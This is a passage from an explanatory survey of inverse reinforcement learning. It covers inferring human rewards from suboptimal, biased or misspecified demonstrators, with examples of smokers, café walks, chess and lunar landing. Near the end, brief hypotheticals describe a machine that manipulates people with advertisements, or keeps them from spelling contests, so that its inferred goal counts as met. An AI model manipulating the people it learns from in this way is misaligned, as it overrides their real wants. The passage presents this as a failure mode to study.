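
Syed and Schapire's learner can outperform the expert because the designer specifies whether each feature is good or bad. They model learning as a game against an opponent who chooses the reward but can't reverse the sign of a feature. The learner can always at least match the expert, and if some policy is better on every feature, it beats the expert whatever the true weights are. In a driving simulator, one expert drove fast and ignored collisions. The learner drove just as fast but had 0.5 collisions a second instead of 1.1. When a second expert drove slowly and tried to crash, the learner drove at medium speed and never hit anything or left the road. It got the same results with no expert at all, so its improvement on the second expert came entirely from knowing the signs. If the designer isn't sure of the signs and includes each feature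 in both directions, the learner loses this advantage and only mimics the expert.

Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, build on a similar assumption. They treat each demonstration as acceptable to the person who gave it and train a policy to beat it on every cost feature by a margin. If the person's costs only ever rise with those features, a run that does this must also be acceptable. They tested the method on demonstrations from people landing a simulated spacecraft with a game controller. The people scored 173 on average and the learner scored 193, while all the standard methods they tried scored below zero. But the success was fragile, since four other versions of their method scored between −487 and 6.

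A learner can also use a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) trains a reward function to give higher totals to higher-ranked demonstrations, then uses reinforcement learning to maximise it. This depends on excellent play differing from mediocre play in the same way that mediocre play differs from poor play. Given 12 ranked demonstrations by partly trained programs, the learner outscored the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, but 0 in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. With correctly ranked demonstrations by novice human players, it beat the best player in three of five games.

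The method can work with imperfect rankings. In a simulated hopping task, it tolerated errors in about 15% of the pairs. Brown and colleagues also paid people online to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations. These rankings were only 63% to 88% accurate, but the learner still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

IRLEED, the method in Beliaev and Pedarsani's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2025), needs no rankings, but each demonstration must be labelled with the person who gave it. It fits one shared reward and gives each person their own β and a personal deviation from that reward. If three equally consistent teachers act as though grass costs 1.5, 2 and 2.8, the shared cost comes out at about 2.1. The method penalises large deviations, because otherwise deviations alone could explain everyone's behaviour. If all three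 teachers overestimate the cost of grass by the same amount, however, the error ends up in the shared reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani give no guarantee that IRLEED finds the true reward. In a lunar landing task with inaccurate and erratic simulated demonstrators, it scored 1.34 times as much as the best demonstrator, while the same algorithm without the estimates of expertise scored 0.81 times as much. With good demonstrators, the two versions scored about the same.

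*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest guarantee. It needs no model of how mistakes arise, only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy. Suppose one teacher takes the road, another takes the shortcut, and neither route costs more than 1 above the best. The first teacher's choice means that grass costs at least 1.33, and the second's means that it costs at most 2, so together they narrow the cost even though at least one of them has usually made a mistake. Kim and colleagues prove that enough suitably varied demonstrators can reveal which rewards make the best policy optimal, even if none of them comes close to following it.

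They tested this on a grid with 20 portals that shortened the route, where each demonstrator knew about only one portal. The score measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the learned reward, so lower was better. With 20 demonstrators, the score fell from 0.389 to 0.043 for their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 for maximum entropy IRL. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model had to learn to prefer a correct answer to a nearly correct one. With all five demonstrators, the model did so 75% of the time using their method. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, worse than guessing, because the demonstrations contained far more wrong uses of each tool than right ones.

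Limits on the demonstrators' errors can rule out the true reward if they are too strict, and they rule out very little if they are too loose. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results, but they acknowledge that choosing them in a principled way is an open problem.

### When the same mistake happens every day

Assuming random noise lets a learner use imperfect demonstrations, infer the strength of a preference and sometimes outperform the teacher, but it also means treating each mistake as unrelated to the one before. Each demonstrator on Kim and colleagues' grid ignored the same 19 portals every time, and the Boltzmann formula can't represent such a consistent mistake.

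*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the formula gives route A a 12% chance each morning, those four days had a probability of about one in 5,000. The model still gives route B an 88% chance on the fifth day, because past choices don't affect its prediction once the reward is known. Deliberate errors cause the same problem. A taxi driver might always take the long way round to run up the fare, and the passenger wouldn't want a robot to learn from that. If the learner can change the reward, it can explain the repeated choice only by concluding that the walker prefers route A, or that the driver likes the long way round.

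## What if the demonstrator's mistakes are systematic?

Suppose a smoker wants to quit but still smokes on 80% of the occasions when they could. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 infers that smoking is worth ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 more to this person than abstaining. More observations make this estimate more precise, but don't correct it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.9 to 1.9 after 100 occasions, and from about 1.34 to 1.44 after 10,000.

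Checking the learner's predictions would not reveal the error either, because it correctly predicts smoking on 80% of occasions. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) use a similar smoker in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* to argue that a model can predict behaviour well and still fail to identify what the person values.

### Preferences that change as the moment approaches

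One common explanation for this kind of behaviour is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience. The discount factor γ shrinks a reward by the same proportion at every step, so a preference between two future rewards never changes just because time passes. A hyperbolic discount is steep at first and then flattens. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which counts as $55. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

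Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker 6.39 units of pleasure now and does 10 units of harm a day later. When the smoker is about to light up, the harm counts as 5, so smoking comes out ahead by 1.39 and the person smokes 80% of the time. A day earlier, the pleasure counts as 3.20 and the harm as 3.33, so the same person would rather not smoke tomorrow. Without discounting, each cigarette leaves them 3.61 worse off. If the smoker cares about this undiscounted total, the Boltzmann learner gets both the sign and the size of the cigarette's value wrong.

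The 80% figure doesn't distinguish this smoker from someone who gets 1.39 of pleasure from a cigarette and suffers no harm, because both would smoke equally often. But this smoker might throw away the packet the evening before, while the other person would have no reason to. A learner that models hyperbolic discounting can use this as evidence, whereas one that doesn't will treat throwing away one packet and buying another the next morning as random error.

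### The doughnut shop on the way to the café

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and impatience together. Their characters walk across a small grid to a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Whether she prefers the café or the doughnuts, this isn't the best plan, since a doughnut lover would have gone to the nearer branch. Evans and colleagues call her *naive* because she doesn't foresee that she will give in to temptation. They call Beth *sophisticated* because she foresees that she would give in and takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop.

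The learner can infer a lot about Alice's preferences from her walk if it knows how she discounts. Suppose there is only one doughnut shop, 3 steps from her starting point, and the café is 6 steps away. Where her route passes closest to the shop, the doughnut is 1 step away and the café is 4. With k = 1, she sets off for the café only if it is worth more than 1.75 times as much to her as the doughnut, and she turns aside for the doughnut only if the café is worth less than 2.5 times as much. If she does both, the café's value to her must be between 1.75 and 2.5 times the doughnut's.

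The program starts with many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error, and calculates how probable each one is given Beth's walk. It often finds several good explanations. For example, if the noodle shop is closed, Beth may have taken the long route because she wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed.

Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with people's. In the first experiment, 120 people who had seen the character go to the café twice gave the highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. In the second, people who knew nothing about the character's tastes or knowledge wrote their own explanations. Most mentioned a false belief, a preference or temptation, and these were also the program's three leading explanations.

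In the third experiment, a character chose doughnuts on two trips and took Beth's detour to the café on one. The program gave a 59% probability that this character preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. Of 50 people, 27 (54%) said that the character preferred the café. Coin tosses would give about the same result, so this is weak evidence that people favour the café. It does suggest that they don't simply count choices, because then nearly everyone would have said doughnuts.

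These experiments test whether the program's inferences match people's. They can't test whether those inferences are correct, because the characters were fictional and had no preferences to recover. Evans and colleagues assume that people are good at reading each other in simple, familiar situations. That is reasonable for choices about doughnuts, but they acknowledge that the field needs another standard for judging such programs.

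### Actions, information and plans

Impatience is one of many things about a person that a learner can model incorrectly. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans discuss three others: the person's available actions, their information, and their plans that extend beyond the period the data covers.

If a learner wrongly believes that someone could have taken an action, it may conclude that they place a high value on not taking it. Recognising what counts as an action is also difficult. Suppose a video shows a pilot who is attacked and hits back by reflex. Whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values depends on what went on in the pilot's head, which the camera can't record. If a program labels the actions in the video before IRL begins, its labels already depend on an assumption about whether the blow was deliberate.

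If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes full information would infer that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. Steinhardt and Evans also mention a person who keeps forgetting and resetting their passwords. A learner might infer that this person enjoys resetting passwords.

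In one simulation of procrastination, a person has nine days to finish a tedious task. Doing the work has a reward of −1, and the learner has to infer the reward for finishing. Finishing early is slightly better, so a fully rational person would either do the work on the first day or never do it. This person waits until the last day. After six days, a learner that allows only for random error assigns a very high probability to the reward being less than 1, which is too little to justify the work. When the person finishes after all, the learner's estimate returns to roughly where it began, because it now explains all the behaviour as random error. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to the reward being that low.

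Long plans make values hard to infer even when the demonstrator is patient. Suppose someone does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A learner that infers they enjoy boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A learner that infers the goal can get all 100 right, but if it makes two mistakes about how the plan unfolds, it scores worse than the one that got the person's motive wrong. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that the details of someone's work would show that it served a goal, so the better explanation would also predict better. They reply that this can't be taken for granted, since in language modelling, simple models with no built-in grammar had predicted text better than models built on linguistic theory.

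More data would help only if it were the right kind. Internet companies have short records of many people and long records of what some of them do online. A long online record might show a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam and the job that followed.

### Options the person never had

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when the learner is wrong about a person's *choice set*, the options the person was choosing between. In their example, a shop sells two packets of peanuts, and a shopper notices only the expensive one with the flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that thinks the shopper compared both packets infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

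*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone who knows about the better option but can't carry it out. This person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. The arm has many joints, and the best the person can do is spill 75% of the coffee. The robot initially assigns equal probability to two possible goals, keeping the coffee in the cup and spilling it.

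What the learner infers depends on which alternatives its model includes for the person. Suppose the reward is either plus or minus the share of the coffee spilled, and β is 4.

| Spills the robot thinks were possible | Probability of "keep it in" after one demonstration | After three |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 75 or 100% (the truth) | 73% | 95% |
| 75% only | 50% | 50% |

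If the robot assumes the person had the full range of alternatives, it infers that anyone who wanted to keep the coffee in the cup would have spilled less, and it soon becomes almost certain of the opposite of what the person wants. If it assumes the person had no alternative, it learns nothing. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, for a perfectly rational person, the worst result of overestimating their options is that the robot learns the wrong reward, while the worst result of underestimating them is that it learns nothing. The best option in the person's real choice set is still the best when other options are removed, so underestimating the set can't rule out their true reward.

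They therefore have the robot compare each demonstration only with similar or simpler movements, such as noisy versions of the demonstration itself. They report that this inferred people's goals better than existing methods did in simulations and a user study. However, the robot then can't easily tell a clumsy tilt from a deliberate one. It also can't rely on waiting to see what else the person can do, because people avoid movements they don't want to make. Someone with β = 5 who can turn the cup over, but is trying to only tilt it, has at most a 29% chance of turning it over even once in 50 demonstrations.

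Freedman and colleagues prove that errors about the choice set do no harm on average when the person would choose the same option from either set and each set is equally likely to be mistaken for the other. For every harmful error, the reverse error then helps by the same amount. Real errors are unlikely to balance in this way, because a designer who assumes that people can do anything errs in the same direction every time.

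In their simulations on small grids with patches of lava, the median loss was zero for every kind of error. The largest losses came when the person's set lacked the best option and each set contained options missing from the other. These losses were about ten times as large as the worst losses from the most similar kinds of error.

They also tested a plausible human mistake. The simulated person assumed that every route had to end at the goal, while the robot treated the goal as one feature among several. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, but the person didn't consider it and demonstrated a long route through lava instead. The robot inferred that the person had considered the safer route and rejected it. This misunderstanding reduced the reward by 0.666, compared with a reward of 2 for reaching the goal.

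### Which errors a model can tolerate

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how much error a learner can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* exactly when the three common behavioural models still lead to the right answer. They assume the learner is given the person's entire policy, an accurate model of the environment and the correct discount factor.

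| Assumed model | When it finds the right best policies | When it ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Only if the model is correct | Not in general, even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | If the person's most frequent action in each state is the best one | If the person is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | If the model is correct, apart from the weight on varied behaviour |

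A learner that uses the Boltzmann model can still identify the best policies whatever pattern a person's errors follow, as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other. The smoker doesn't meet this condition, and neither does someone who walks to work by the longer route every day. The learner most needs help in these cases, because the person's usual behaviour is the mistake.

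A wrong β makes no difference in these theorems because it only rescales the reward. It can still do harm when the learner has few observations or when part of the reward is fixed, as the penalty for road was in the example of the robot crossing the grass.

### Small errors and large consequences

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of a person gives a nearly correct reward. They describe a reward by a list of numbers θ, such as feature weights, and measure the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's real behaviour. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

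Hong and colleagues' first answer is no. They show that when actions are continuous, as with the angle of a steering wheel, for any set of demonstrations there could be a person who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the one the learner infers. They construct this person by raising the probability of actions in tiny intervals around the recorded ones. The intervals are too narrow to change the person's overall behaviour much, but they contain every action the learner sees. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, since it would be strange to be strongly drawn to one exact steering angle but not to the angles right next to it.

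Their second answer rules out such people by assuming *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if raising some part of the reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Under this assumption, and if only one reward fits the data best, the average squared error in the reward satisfies

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average KL divergence),

where θ̃ is the inferred reward, θ* is the true one, and c measures how strongly log-concave the policies are. A better model therefore gives a better guarantee. Because the error is squared, the KL divergence has to fall to a quarter of its value to halve the limit on the distance between the two rewards.

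Hong and colleagues also show that if the learner assumes the wrong discount factor, the KL divergence is at most proportional to the size of the mistake. This upper limit can be very loose. For a problem with two actions and rewards of up to 0.9, mistaking a discount factor of 0.89 for 0.9 gives a limit of 3.27, which is about the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads once in 2,800 tosses. Hong and colleagues prove a similar result for people who misunderstand how their actions affect the world.

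Log-concavity can fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where going up is the best action if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They therefore tested directly how errors in the model affect errors in the reward. In small gridworlds, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip or cared too much about the near future. In *Lunar Lander*, a spacecraft-landing game, they either misjudged how strongly the engines pushed or were still learning to play. In each case, a small error in the model led to a small error in the reward.

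Hong and colleagues then collected *Lunar Lander* games from ten people, who tended to crash before reaching the landing pad because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The learner had to infer the pad's position. The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten players and gave the learner a series of models that mixed this program with a near-optimal player. The more the model resembled the human players, the smaller the error in the inferred position.

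This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The learner had only one number to infer, and each better model contained more of the correct answer. A researcher who adds hyperbolic discounting to a model of smokers doesn't have the correct answer to mix in, and could make the model more accurate about some choices but less accurate about others.

### No guarantee, however small the mistake

Skalse and Abate (2023) thought that a nearly correct discount factor would probably lead to a similar ranking of policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that this is not guaranteed. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders are 1 apart and unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the learner's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the learned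 reward cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one under any of the three common models.

The motorway example from earlier shows why. Suppose two drivers both have a discount factor of 0.89. The first has the original rewards, and the second has the same rewards plus potential shaping. The fast lane has a potential of 600, so the shaping adds 534 for pulling out and subtracts 600 for pulling back in. Discounting reduces the later 600 to 534, so the two amounts cancel and both drivers overtake.

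Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9. Both drivers behave the same way, so it infers the same reward for both. But at 0.9, the later loss counts as 540 and no longer cancels. Overtaking is worth 8.13 under the first driver's reward and 2.13 under the second's, while staying behind the lorry is worth 3 under both, so a single inferred reward can't be right about both drivers. With larger bonuses and penalties, two such drivers' rewards can come as close as we like to ranking policies in opposite orders. Any inferred reward must then be a distance of about 0.5 or more from at least one of them.

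The problem can still arise when the mistake about the discount factor is smaller, but it requires more extreme rewards. The second driver's extra rewards are already hundreds of times as large as any other reward on the road. As on the slippery grid, a short list of features would exclude them. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is still among those allowed.

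They prove the same result for a learner that is wrong about how actions affect the environment, even if only for one action in one state. They also give an exact test for the Boltzmann model. The inferred reward is guaranteed to be within ε of the truth only if the person always behaves like a Boltzmann-rational person whose reward is within ε of the real person's. The smoker fails this test because he behaves like someone with the opposite preference, which is as far away as possible.

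A third result covers small errors in observing the person's behaviour. Suppose one person prefers tea by 0.01 and another prefers coffee by 0.01. With β = 1, the first chooses tea 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. A tiny error in these percentages can reverse the inferred preference. Excluding small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because a reward can contain large numbers that cancel out, as the second driver's does.

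### Why the two accounts differ

Hong and colleagues are optimistic about better models of people, while Skalse and Abate think that reliable inference may be prohibitively difficult. They disagree partly because they measure error differently. If a machine mistook the tea drinker for the coffee drinker, Hong and colleagues would count the error as tiny, because the two rewards are numerically close. Skalse and Abate would count it as the largest possible error, because a machine that maximised the inferred reward would always serve the wrong drink.

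A learner that doesn't know β can't tell whether a demonstrator is almost indifferent or just careless, so it can't assume that this hardly matters to them. Large numerical differences can also mislead, since doubling every reward leaves all decisions the same.

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of error | Numerical distance between the rewards | Difference in how they rank policies |
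| Rewards that fit the data | One best fit | Often many |
| What the guarantee covers | The average error for the true reward | The worst error over all allowed rewards |
| Slightly wrong discount factor | Limit on the error grows in proportion | No guarantee better than 0.5 |

In their longer paper on ambiguity and misspecification, Skalse and Abate object that a single best fit is rare in practice and that Hong and colleagues don't settle whether log-concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues recognise that a numerically accurate reward doesn't guarantee good behaviour everywhere, since some new environment could always magnify a small error.

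The results don't contradict each other. If the task has a few known features and the person's behaviour changes smoothly with them, we have good reason to expect a better model to give a better reward. If nobody can list what matters, as with human values in general, the rewards that Skalse and Abate worry about are much harder to exclude. The smoker is a problem under either result because the model's error is large. Under the smoker's true reward, the Boltzmann formula predicts smoking on fewer than 3% of occasions instead of 80%.

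### When a known bias helps

Hong and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Chan, Critch and Dragan, *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference*, which found that a learner that knows how a demonstrator is irrational can infer the reward better than it could from an optimal demonstrator. According to Skalse and Abate, the same study confirmed that a wrong model of the demonstrator can cause large errors, and that these errors can shrink as the model improves.

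In the walk to the café, for example, a perfectly patient person who goes straight there reveals only that they prefer the café to a doughnut. Alice sets off for the café but gives in on the way, which shows that the café is worth between 1.75 and 2.5 times as much to her as the doughnut. A person who is still learning could be informative for a similar reason. If the algorithm knows how newcomers to an area usually experiment, it can infer that someone who tries a short cut five times before giving it up probably finds the two routes closer in value than someone who gives up after one attempt.

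The extra information is only as reliable as the model of the bias. If Alice's k is 2 instead of 1, the same walk means that the café is worth between 1.86 and 3 times as much as the doughnut. A learner that assumes k = 1 would then rule out every value between 2.5 and 3, which might include the true one.

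## Can a person's biases be inferred together with their values?

A learner that knows how a person errs can correct for it, but in the examples so far someone had to tell the learner which errors to consider. Ideally, the learner would infer both the person's biases and their values from the same behaviour. Suppose someone plays chess every evening and always loses. They may want to win but play badly. They might instead want to lose, to please a young opponent, and be skilled at choosing losing moves. Or they may not care who wins and move the pieces out of habit. All three explanations fit the same moves, but a machine that took over this person's games should play differently in each case.

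Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, prove that a person's biases and values can't both be inferred from behaviour alone, however much of it the learner observes. The learner also needs an assumption about the person that observation can't supply.

### A planner and a reward

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person as a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function, and the *planner* p is whatever turns what the person wants into what they do, including every bias and mistake. Formally, a planner takes any reward function and returns a policy, so a pair explains the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

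To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume that the learner knows the environment and the person's entire policy. The learner knows what the chess player would do in every position, including positions that will never come up, so it can't learn anything from further observation.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. With this planner, the player's moves are consistent with a wish to win, to lose or to keep as many pawns as possible on white squares. The moves do rule out some pairs of planner and reward, such as perfect play combined with a wish to win, but they don't rule out any reward on its own.

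Watching a rational demonstrator in other environments can narrow down the reward. This may not help when their biases are also unknown, because a planner can also account for whatever the person does elsewhere. Evans and colleagues' program did infer preferences and impatience together from a walk to a café. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it chose from only six planners, none of which worked against the reward it was given. Their theorem implies that some such restriction is necessary, so they don't mean this as a criticism.

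A second theorem shows that, in any environment, a machine that relies only on the person's behaviour could fall short of the best result by at least half the maximum shortfall, whatever it does. This is because every reward R has an opposite, −R, that also fits the behaviour. Suppose the machine can achieve any result at chess, and a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If the player wants to win, the worst the machine can do is lose every game, which falls 2 short of the best result. Drawing every game falls 1 short whether the player wants to win or lose. Winning more often reduces the shortfall if the player wants to win but increases it by the same amount if the player wants to lose, so the machine cannot guarantee a shortfall of less than 1.

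This is a worst case. A machine that won every game would serve most players well, because most want to win. But that is general knowledge about chess players, which we couldn't infer from this player's moves.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When many curves pass through the same points, scientists usually prefer the simplest. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, the conference version published later in 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong show why this preference doesn't solve the problem. They measure the complexity of an explanation by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

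Any pair of values and biases that explains a person's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so a program specifying the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Three such pairs come very close to this limit.

| Planner | Reward | The chess player, on this account | A machine maximising this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Cares about nothing | Could do anything |
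| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | Wants to make exactly these moves | Would copy every blunder |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | Wants to make any other move and fails every time | Would avoid the player's moves, good or bad |

Each pair needs only the program for π and a few more lines. The greedy planner, for example, loops through the available actions and keeps the best. Mindermann and Armstrong call these pairs *degenerate* because none is a believable account of a person.

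Simplicity also fails to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

If p is a weak player's method of choosing moves, then −p is the method of a player who is trying to lose and makes exactly the same moves. The program describing the second player is longer than the program describing the first by little more than two minus signs.

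Other measures of simplicity don't solve this. Penalising programs that take a long time to run would count against the greedy planner, which has to run the program for π once for each available action, or about 30 times in a typical chess position, but not against the indifferent planner, which runs it only once. The other two degenerate pairs can be nearly as fast if the planner can read the reward's program and take a shortcut. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a combination that uses the first pair in some situations and the second in the rest.

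### Is the reasonable explanation more complicated?

Mindermann and Armstrong prove that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest, and that a pair and its negative are about equally simple. Both results require a programming language in which operations such as adding a minus sign take little code. They also conjecture that a *reasonable* pair, one that agrees with human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, is more complex than the degenerate ones. This would be hard to prove, because nobody can write down a reasonable pair.

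They give three arguments for this claim. The first is that a reasonable pair has to specify how strong each bias is in every situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The second is that judgements about rationality differ between cultures and individuals, and people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. A pair that matches someone's judgements therefore contains information about the judge as well as the person observed. The third is that people have tried to explain human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate wants from mistakes.

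The first and third arguments show that a reasonable pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and they don't show that the pair takes more code than the behaviour alone. If the brain stored a list of wants and had a separate process for pursuing them, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might run that process on that list. The reasonable pair would then be as simple as any other. Armstrong and Mindermann's earlier version makes this gap explicit with a theorem that the reasonable pair is more complex if the size of the person's errors in each situation is still complex even once the policy is known. They acknowledge that a simple way of calculating the errors from the policy would undermine this assumption.

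Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity may favour the reasonable pair only by a small margin. Simplicity is usually turned into probability by halving an explanation's probability for each extra bit of code, so an explanation 10 bits shorter than its rival is about 1,000 times as likely. But a different programming language could reverse a lead of that size. One language might have a short command for "win" and build "lose" out of it, while another does the opposite. Mindermann and Armstrong concede that in a suitably designed language the single symbol 0 could stand for the reasonable pair, making that pair the simplest explanation. But the designer of that language would already need to know the answer, and what makes a language reasonable is an open question.

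In most sciences, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because wrong theories eventually make wrong predictions. Here, all the pairs always make the same predictions about behaviour, so no observation can correct a bad initial preference among them.

Physics has degenerate explanations too, such as a "law of nature" that simply lists everything that ever happens. These don't worry physicists, but that doesn't undermine the argument, because physicists mostly want to predict what will happen, including in experiments nobody has run. A machine that only had to predict the chess player's next move could also use any of the pairs. But this machine needs the right pair, because it has to keep what the player wants and discard the player's mistakes.

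### How people read each other

People do this all the time. If the chess player groans after losing a queen, most onlookers will guess that they wanted to keep it. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which go beyond a preference for simple explanations and aren't learned from observation. Such an assumption lets a learner choose between pairs of biases and values that produce exactly the same behaviour.

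Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a contestant in a spelling competition who has to spell "normative". He says N, O, A, then swears, calls himself an idiot and blushes. The swearing and blushing are just more behaviour, and a degenerate pair can explain them as easily as it explains the spelling. But if the designer assumes that signs of shame usually mean that someone has failed to get what they wanted, the blush is evidence that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly. Simplicity now becomes useful, because assuming that shame means much the same thing each time is simpler than giving every blush its own meaning. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that the machine mustn't make minimising shame its goal. It could achieve that by keeping people away from spelling competitions.

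Looking inside the person's head might also help. Suppose a poker player has a full house and would lose only if her opponent had four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. She stays in. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him and trust his confidence. These two rewards are exact opposites. If she were a computer program, we could check whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in when it is above a half, or estimates it from her opponent's manner and stays in when it is below a half. This works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance, and human brains have no such labels. In practice, we would watch how she plays when she knows her opponent's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that by then we are already making many normative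 assumptions.

The same ambiguity arises when a machine can influence the person it is learning from. Suppose it shows someone a manipulative advertisement and they buy the product. The purchase could mean that they now want the product and are acting sensibly, or that their wants haven't changed and the advertisement led them to act against those wants. A machine that accepted the first explanation could count it as a success whenever it changed people's wants to ones that were easier to satisfy.

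### Learning the planner from examples

If we knew what the chess player wanted on some occasions, we could find out how well they play. Suppose we offer them £1,000 for a win. If they still lose, they are probably a weak player and may well want to win in the evenings too. If they win easily, something other than weakness must explain the evening losses. This assumes that the player wants the money and chooses moves the same way whether or not money is at stake.

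*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea on simulated demonstrators that moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One demonstrator planned perfectly. Two discounted hyperbolically, like the walkers who passed the doughnut shop, and one looked only a few steps ahead. Of the last two, one was overconfident and the other underconfident about where its moves would take it. Each of the six also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann formula, for a total of twelve.

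A neural network stood in for the unknown planner. It took a map and a reward, and returned a policy. The researchers could hold the rewards fixed and train the network to match the demonstrator's behaviour, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards. They compared several ways of combining these steps:

- *Known rewards.* The network learned the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards. The program then froze the network and used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 other examples.
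- *Near-optimal start.* The network first learned to imitate a perfect planner. The program then adjusted the network and the rewards together on 8,000 examples with unknown rewards.
- *No starting point.* The program adjusted both together from scratch.

They also tried assuming a perfect or a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. They scored each method by the share of the greatest possible reward that a machine would collect if it planned perfectly with the inferred rewards. They also measured how often each method correctly predicted the demonstrator's next action after the walls had moved. The table averages their results over the demonstrators.

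| Method | Reward, no random errors | Reward, random errors | Reward, all twelve | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% | 59% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% | 59% |
| Learn planner, known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 60% |
| Learn both, near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% | 61% |
| Learn both, no starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 69% |
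| Exact planner instead of a network | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% | 24% |

The method with no starting point predicted behaviour best for all twelve demonstrators, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. It had found combinations of planner and reward that fitted the data without separating the two correctly, as the theorem implies. The exact planner, a conventional planning algorithm, was the worst at predicting actions, but it found the best rewards when the demonstrators made no random errors. As with the smoker, accurate predictions didn't mean the learner had correctly inferred what the demonstrator wanted.

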